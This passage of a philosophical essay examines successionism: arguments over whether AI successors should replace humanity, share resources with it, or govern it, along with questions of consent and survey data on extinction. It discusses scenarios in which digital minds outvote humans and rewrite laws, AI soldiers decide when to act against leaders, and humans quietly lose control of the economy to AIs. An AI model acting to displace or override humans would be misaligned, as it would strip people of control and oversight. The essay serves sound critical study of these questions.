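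But keeping the "token number" of humans that Shiller allows would require so little sacrifice that even a slight extra weight could justify it. So Cohen gives a strong argument against extinction, but a much weaker one for keeping humanity's present size and power.

### Frick on the value of humanity

Frick considers two explanations of why we should prevent extinction. The first is that we should make the number of happy lives as large as possible, and extinction would prevent a vast number of them. But this also implies that people have reason to fill the Earth, and then the rest of the galaxy, with happy children. It also supports Shiller's position if artificial beings can be happier and more numerous than humans.

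Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, prefers the other explanation, that humanity has final value and the right response to that value is to sustain it. He points to human abilities, including using language, reasoning, acting morally, making art and understanding our own history. People who want to save the tiger want there to be tigers, not as many tigers as India can hold. Similarly, someone who values friendship tries to be a good friend rather than collect as many friends as possible.

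This fits what many people believe about having children. A couple who could have a happy child but choose not to don't seem to make the world worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, though he rejects it. By itself, the intuition suggests that nothing bad would happen if every couple made the same choice. Frick can say that the end of humanity would be a loss even though no particular child's absence is.

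Broome's main objection is that neutrality is "greedy", because a supposedly neutral change can cancel out a harm. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 60, and we add Ben with a welfare of 50. If adding him is neutral, the new world is no worse than the old one. A third world, where Ann has 55 and Ben has 70, seems better than the second, so it can't be worse than the first. But compared with the first world, Ann has lost 5 units, and the only other change is that we added Ben.

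This is a serious problem for neutrality, but Frick's case for preserving humanity doesn't depend on solving it. Someone who thinks every happy child makes the world slightly better can also think that humanity has final value.

The machine heirs are a harder test because they can also reason, make art and act morally, so they would presumably have the same kind of value. Frick can reply that we would still have lost humanity, just as planting a new forest doesn't save the old one. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups him with Cohen because both views treat humanity as something to conserve.

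Whether we would have lost humanity depends on what humanity is. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his article and leaves it open. The same work suggests that people usually think of humanity as something more like a corporate body, separate from its members, rather than as just all the humans alive.

An orchestra can outlast everyone who founded it. It might survive even after its last human player retired if robots had joined one at a time, learned from the older players and performed beside them for decades, but not if the owners had dismissed everyone and handed the sheet music to machines. The machine heirs arrive only when we are gone, so they are more like the second case. Frick's argument therefore counts against replacing us with them, but perhaps not against letting machines join humanity gradually, like Savulescu's silicon neighbours. If humanity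 is instead a biological species that no robot could join, its survival is easier to define, but it is less clear why its value should depend on language, reason and art, which a robot could also have.

### A successor as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, also think we should preserve humanity, but they would have us create artificial successors if extinction became very likely. They have in mind slow disasters, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, in which humans have no other planet to move to.

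They rely on an argument by the philosopher Guy Kahane. If sentient life exists only on Earth, then all the value in the universe is here, and humans account for most of it. Our extinction would then be a loss on a cosmic scale, and we should try to rescue some of the value.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, where a mother hopes that a robot, Klara, will learn to imitate her sick daughter and take the girl's place if she dies. A robot could likewise study one person's voice, memories, tastes and affections. There wouldn't be enough robots to copy everybody, and people would never agree on whom to copy or which traits to keep, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm decide. But somebody would have to train the algorithm, and people would disagree about that too. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves wonder whether a population of kind,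 submissive Klaras would make the best society.

They accept that their robots would probably not be conscious, but think the robots would preserve part of humanity's value. The robots could add to knowledge and treat each other well. They might restart life from chemicals and guide evolution towards beings like us.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary in the same journal, describes the plan as a kind of insurance policy. It accepts that we should prepare for the worst, but objects that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. It also questions the hope that a network of successors could hold off a hostile superintelligence, since machines that could do that could probably have saved the humans too.

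Its main objection is that successors would need to be conscious. Suppose doctors could add many years to your life, but you would spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything. You might write a great novel, but neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. The commentary says that few of us would want those years, and that a world of unconscious robots would be worth little for the same reason.

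This is persuasive about robots that merely carry on without us, but less so about robots that could bring conscious life back. Those robots could be valuable even if they feel nothing, just as the seeds in a seed bank would be extremely valuable after a famine.

Even with conscious robots, the plan gives no more support to replacing humanity now than Panickssery's similar concession about worthy successors did.

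### Lenman's doubt

All of this assumes that extinction would be bad. The British philosopher James Lenman questioned this in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). Humanity will die out eventually, so we can affect only when it happens, and Lenman sees no good impersonal reason to prefer that it happen later. We don't usually think the universe is worse because humans live on one planet instead of ten, so it isn't obvious why it would be worse if they lasted ten thousand more years instead of a million.

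Lenman accepts that dying out could be terrible for the people it happened to, and that people alive now have their own reasons to want descendants. But he thinks these reasons belong to particular generations. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three groups of views about extinction. Equivalence views hold that it is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views add that it would be bad to have no more people, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if we were gone. Lenman is closest to the first group, and Frick clearly belongs to the second.

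Toby Handfield goes further than Lenman, arguing that our main reasons to keep the species going come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it sooner, so our descendants may have to choose between the two kinds of reasons. Even if he is right about them, it doesn't follow that we face that choice now.

Scheffler can accept much of what Lenman says, because most of Scheffler's reasons also depend on who holds them. Lenman might reply that some generation has to be the last, so keeping humanity going only passes the loss on to someone else. That is true, but a mother who takes her son to hospital also only postpones his death. She has a reason to do it because she loves him, and she doesn't need to show that the universe is better if he dies later.

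The comparison with planets is also doubtful, because people build on what earlier generations did. Staying on one planet is like performing a play in one city instead of ten, while ending humanity now is like stopping the play after the second act. Humanity has only recently begun to understand the universe and has not yet learned to live without war, and stopping now would leave both efforts unfinished. However, this reply also implies that the machine heirs would have some value, since they could finish part of what we started.

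Frick's view is more vulnerable to Lenman's challenge. He could say that curators save a painting from a fire even though the paint will crumble one day. But the curators expect people to look at the painting, and if humanity ends, nobody will be left to miss it. To answer Lenman, Frick has to hold that something can be worth preserving even if nobody would ever notice its absence. Many people believe this about species that nobody will ever see, though many others don't.

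If Lenman is right, the case for successionism suffers more than the case for preserving humanity. If it makes no impersonal difference whether conscious beings exist for ten thousand more years or a million, it is hard to see why it should matter impersonally that machines carry on after us. Successionists would then have to appeal to what people now alive care about, and most of those people would rather be succeeded by grandchildren than by machines.

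## Sharing the future, handing over power, and who must agree

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that the future is big enough for both humanity and its successors, though people often assume that only one can have it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks humans might even be better off letting AIs govern. Neither proposal requires anyone to die, but each would change who runs the world, so someone would have to agree to it on everyone else's behalf.

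### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. Unlike Agar's post-persons, it needn't have a higher moral status than ours.

They describe nine ways a digital mind could qualify. Copying software is quick and cheap, so digital minds could soon outnumber us. They would also cost less to keep. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designers could remove boredom, which dulls our pleasures, and perhaps make pleasure as intense as the worst pain. Evolution favored such intense pleasure less, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal.

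Some of these ways work only on particular theories of well-being. For example, if a life goes well when one's preferences are satisfied, then a mind whose only wish was for at least fourteen stars to exist would have a very good life. This may be a reason to doubt the theory, but Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the nine ways to work.

They then compare three ways to divide resources. In the table, each side's favourite scores 100. They roughly estimated the scores for policy C.

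| Policy | Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | Value if only total welfare counts | Value to ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Close to 0 | 100 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.99 | 90 or more |

Policy C loses very little value on the impersonal view. Each extra unit of resources supports about as many happy digital minds as the last, so giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources loses about a ten-thousandth of the value. Humans also lose little, because even that ten-thousandth would make them extremely rich. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is nearly two billion times the power humanity uses now.

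On these figures, fighting over everything would be better for the human side only if its chance of winning was above 90 percent, and for the other side only if its chance was above 99.99 percent. Both chances can't be that high, so at least one side should prefer the bargain, and usually both should.

The same calculation applies to a single person who is unsure which side is right. If she gives the two columns equal weight, she should choose C over B unless she is about 99.99 percent sure that only total welfare counts. But a convinced utilitarian wouldn't weight them equally, because he thinks far more is at stake in the utilitarian column.

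### How the bargain could break down

People would make this bargain while they were still in charge, but it would hold only if the digital minds kept it once nobody could force them to.

Humans could lose their share without anyone stealing it. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income from a fixed budget of $100 trillion a year, so that 10 billion humans get $10,000 each. A billion digital minds then join the scheme, and their number doubles every month. After four months they outnumber the humans, and if each of them has a vote, they can rewrite the property laws. After a year there are about 4,100 billion of them, and the basic income has fallen to $24 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live comfortably but would leave a human to starve. Economic growth would delay this, but not for long if the minds kept doubling.

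Shulman and Bostrom think we would change the rules for humans too if humans could multiply as fast as digital minds. They imagine people who can pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably ration births, or make parents pay a deposit to cover each child's needs. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share their one vote with their copies. So similar rules for digital minds wouldn't discriminate against them.

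This seems right about numbers, but it doesn't explain why a human should keep getting far more resources than a digital mind who could use them better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most of us accept extra spending on some minorities, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhinos are probably the closest comparison, because we protect them for being the particular creatures they are, and Cohen gave the same kind of reason for keeping existing things.

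The bargain would also limit humans. If the human population grew by 1 percent a year and humanity's share stayed at a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, the power available per person would fall back to today's level in about 2,150 years.

To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve it and will design later minds to want the same. Humans would then be designing minds to agree with them. Many of us would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to make their daughter feel dutiful towards them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the embryo has a natural default, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that a digital mind might not suffer the inner conflict that the daughter could.

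The reply shows that choosing a mind's preferences can't always be wrong, but it doesn't excuse every choice. Someone who built a mind that longed to work itself to death would also have had to give it some preferences. The preference for leaving humans a ten-thousandth is easier to defend because the mind gives up so little. Even so, if designers made minds that were bound to accept the terms, the minds' acceptance would be no evidence that the terms were fair.

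### Why waiting costs so little

Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible might think we should hurry. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates how many potential lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each century of delay would therefore lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. If only biological humans count, and each star could support 10 billion of them, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

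Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars could support life for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that future. Adding one percentage point to the chance that nobody ever reaches them would lose the same amount in expectation. Someone who cares only about total welfare should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to lower the risk by a single point, and the delays that people can bring about last only years or decades.

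This reasoning is an argument against Verdon's enthusiasm for speed, at least if he hopes to fill the universe with valuable lives. But it doesn't favour humans in particular. Bostrom counts it as a failure if intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, so happy machines that spread through the galaxies after humans were gone might count as a success.

Bostrom recognises that someone with a person-affecting view has more reason to hurry, because people alive now may die of old age before the benefits arrive. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If a superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile on this view only if it lowered the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone by about 0.7 percentage points. For someone who cares about total welfare, a reduction of a ten-millionth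 of a percentage point would be enough.

Waiting is worth even more when people expect to learn something. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and a machine future is worth 150 if the machines are conscious and 0 if they aren't. If there is an 80 percent chance that they are conscious, replacing ourselves today is worth 120 on average, which is better than refusing forever. Now suppose fifty years of research would settle the question. We could then replace ourselves if the machines were conscious and carry on if they weren't, which is worth 140 on average. Even if the research had a one in ten chance of giving the wrong answer, waiting would be worth 134.

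Replacing humanity is irreversible, so we can't try it and then bring humanity back if it goes badly. People who wait can still choose replacement later. A successionist who isn't sure about the machines should therefore want to wait too.

Humanity could destroy itself while it waits. Suppose building a superintelligence now has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, and fifty years of work would halve that. Waiting is then better only if the chance that something else destroys us is below about a quarter of a percent a year, which adds up to more than 11 percent over fifty years. A successionist therefore can't just assume that waiting is safe.

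Bostrom's numbers also make the bargain that he and Shulman propose harder to sustain. A ten-thousandth of 10³⁸ lives a century is 10³⁴, and a utilitarian who already had all the power would think it a terrible waste to leave that much to 10 billion humans. The bargain suits people who are unsure whether utilitarianism is true or whether their side would win, but it gives a confident utilitarian little reason to keep his word once he has won.

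### Alexander's case for handover

In October 2026 Alexander complained on Astral Codex Ten that critics of successionism were grouping people like him with the successionists. He calls true succession "very bad", because the AIs would kill humans or override their interests, but he finds it plausible that a handover to aligned AIs would serve those interests well. After readers corrected him, he conceded that the essays he was complaining about do at least draw this distinction.

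Alexander also answers people who find it hard to believe that AI rulers could serve human interests. He traces this reaction to a nationalist outlook, in which the state expresses the life of a people and its leader should be one of them. He prefers a liberal outlook, in which the state provides services such as public order and redistribution. We would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat presidents differently.

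The weakest of the five arrangements Alexander imagines is "Kemalist AI". Would-be tyrants now need workers to run the economy and soldiers to carry out orders, and both can refuse. Once AIs replace them, whoever commands the AI soldiers could seize power permanently. Requiring several officials to approve each order wouldn't solve the problem, since the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could conspire to divide the future among themselves. He therefore wants AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group.

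The name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which long regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army is a worrying model because it overthrew an elected government in 1960, and the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes, was hanged the next year. Soldiers who believe in democracy still have to decide when somebody is subverting it, and they can be wrong. Human soldiers may at least disagree about a coup, whereas thousands of copies of one AI would probably all make the same mistake.

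In the next arrangement, Americans amend their constitution to let an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 election in which a perfectly aligned Claude 10, a future version of Anthropic's model, runs against JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Claude is smarter than they are, can't lie, wants only to serve, and has sensible views about when to defer to the public. Alexander asks readers not to avoid the question by assuming that the AI will turn out to be evil. He says that white people who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them.

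If all of this were true and the voters knew it, voting for Claude 10 would seem reasonable. Real voters would know only that it appeared honest. They may also want more from a government than good services. People in a colony with clean streets and fair judges may still want independence, so they can decide for themselves what kind of country to be.

Claude 10 is in a better position than a colonial governor, because the voters would have chosen it and could vote it out in 2032. But they could remove it only if the army enforced the result, so Alexander's weakest arrangement might be the hardest to undo. He says that relying on AI soldiers is much like relying on human ones, "just more final."

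Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks a handover may happen without any election. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, he imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing it, and so do the managers of its competitors. Humans could lose control of the whole economy this way without anybody proposing it. Ball says many people in technology expect something like this but rarely say so. He thinks the machines might treat us generously, but also that we might matter less and less.

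### Who could authorise it

Nobody would have consented to Ball's handover, unless buying from the cheapest supplier counts as consent. A critic of Anthropic raises a similar objection to building advanced AI at all. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The critic replies, in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build machines that could replace us. Anthropic helped to consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but those people had no say in whether Claude should exist. The case for a vote is stronger for advanced AI than it was for the steam engine, which nobody voted on either, because AI could come to govern the people who build it.

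If everyone had to agree, nobody would lose power against their will, but out of 8 billion people somebody would always refuse. Even if only one person in a million objected, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Individual consent suits decisions about what belongs to each person separately. A surgeon needs your permission to take your kidney, and your neighbours can't vote to give it for you, or to have you killed to make room for a machine. Shiller's ban on force respects this, since it leaves each couple to decide about their own children.

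Who governs is a shared decision, and democracies usually make it by majority vote. But people can accept losing a vote partly because they might win the next one, and no later vote could reverse a permanent handover of power. Many countries make it hard for a bare majority to change the basic rules. Amending the American constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Germany's Basic Law forbids parliament to abolish democracy by any majority, however large.

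Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that a man can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would then have no freedom left. By the same reasoning, a majority could appoint an AI for four years but not forever. Nor could one country make that choice for the others. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, and an AI that controlled their army would have power over everyone else.

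Future people can't vote, but they may have a great deal at stake. On a person-affecting view, their interests count more directly against a bad handover than against replacement, because replacement would leave no later humans to be harmed, while billions might have to live under AIs that govern badly. Refusing a handover also decides for future people, but they can reverse that decision.

Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, since by then most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. A handover that lapsed unless people renewed it would give each generation a say. But the people deciding whether to renew it might depend on the AIs for nearly everything they knew about the alternatives. And if the AIs were conscious, excluding them from the vote would be hard to justify, which brings back the problem of copies.

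### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They classed as finding extinction uniquely bad those who saw a bigger difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second. They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only the large majority who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

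| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50 | 39 |
| Humanity will reach a utopia if it survives | 77 | 67 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the basic question think mainly about the victims and overlook the lost future. They warn that these answers may not reflect considered views. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, as were people who had made preventing extinction their main cause.

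Sterilisation is the closest of these cases to a peaceful replacement. In the American sample, the difference between the sterilisation version and the basic question could be due to chance, so the British result is weak support for Scheffler. None of the versions mentions machines that carry on after us. In the utopia version, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which a replacement needn't do.

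In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143, between 66 and 70 percent said it would be bad, between 21 and 27 percent said neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said good. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with a lot of suffering, but on average they thought even a painless extinction would be bad. The samples were small and recruited online, and because the question was about extinction in general, the results don't show what people think about AI taking humanity's place.

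The wording of a question can also change the answers a lot. In the first American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the second sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A government that wanted a mandate for a handover could probably get one by choosing how to word the question.

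Surveys can help to measure how much people now alive would lose if no humans came after them, and Shiller's argument depends on that loss being comparatively small. They can't establish whether happy machines would be worth more than humans, because a majority can be wrong about what is valuable or right, as a poll of Europeans in 1700 might well have been about slavery. Opinion also matters directly to consent, because a handover that most people reject doesn't have their consent, even if they are mistaken about its effects.

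A yes vote is harder to interpret, since people may agree to a handover only because they expect it to go well. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the premises behind what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. Optimists and pessimists about the risk to humanity's survival disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. If voters resemble these guests, many would approve a handover because they had accepted an optimistic forecast. If that forecast was wrong, they would have consented without understanding the risks, like a patient whose surgeon misjudged the dangers of an operation.

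Better forecasts wouldn't settle every disagreement, though. A successionist could accept all of Yampolskiy's predictions and still vote for the machines.
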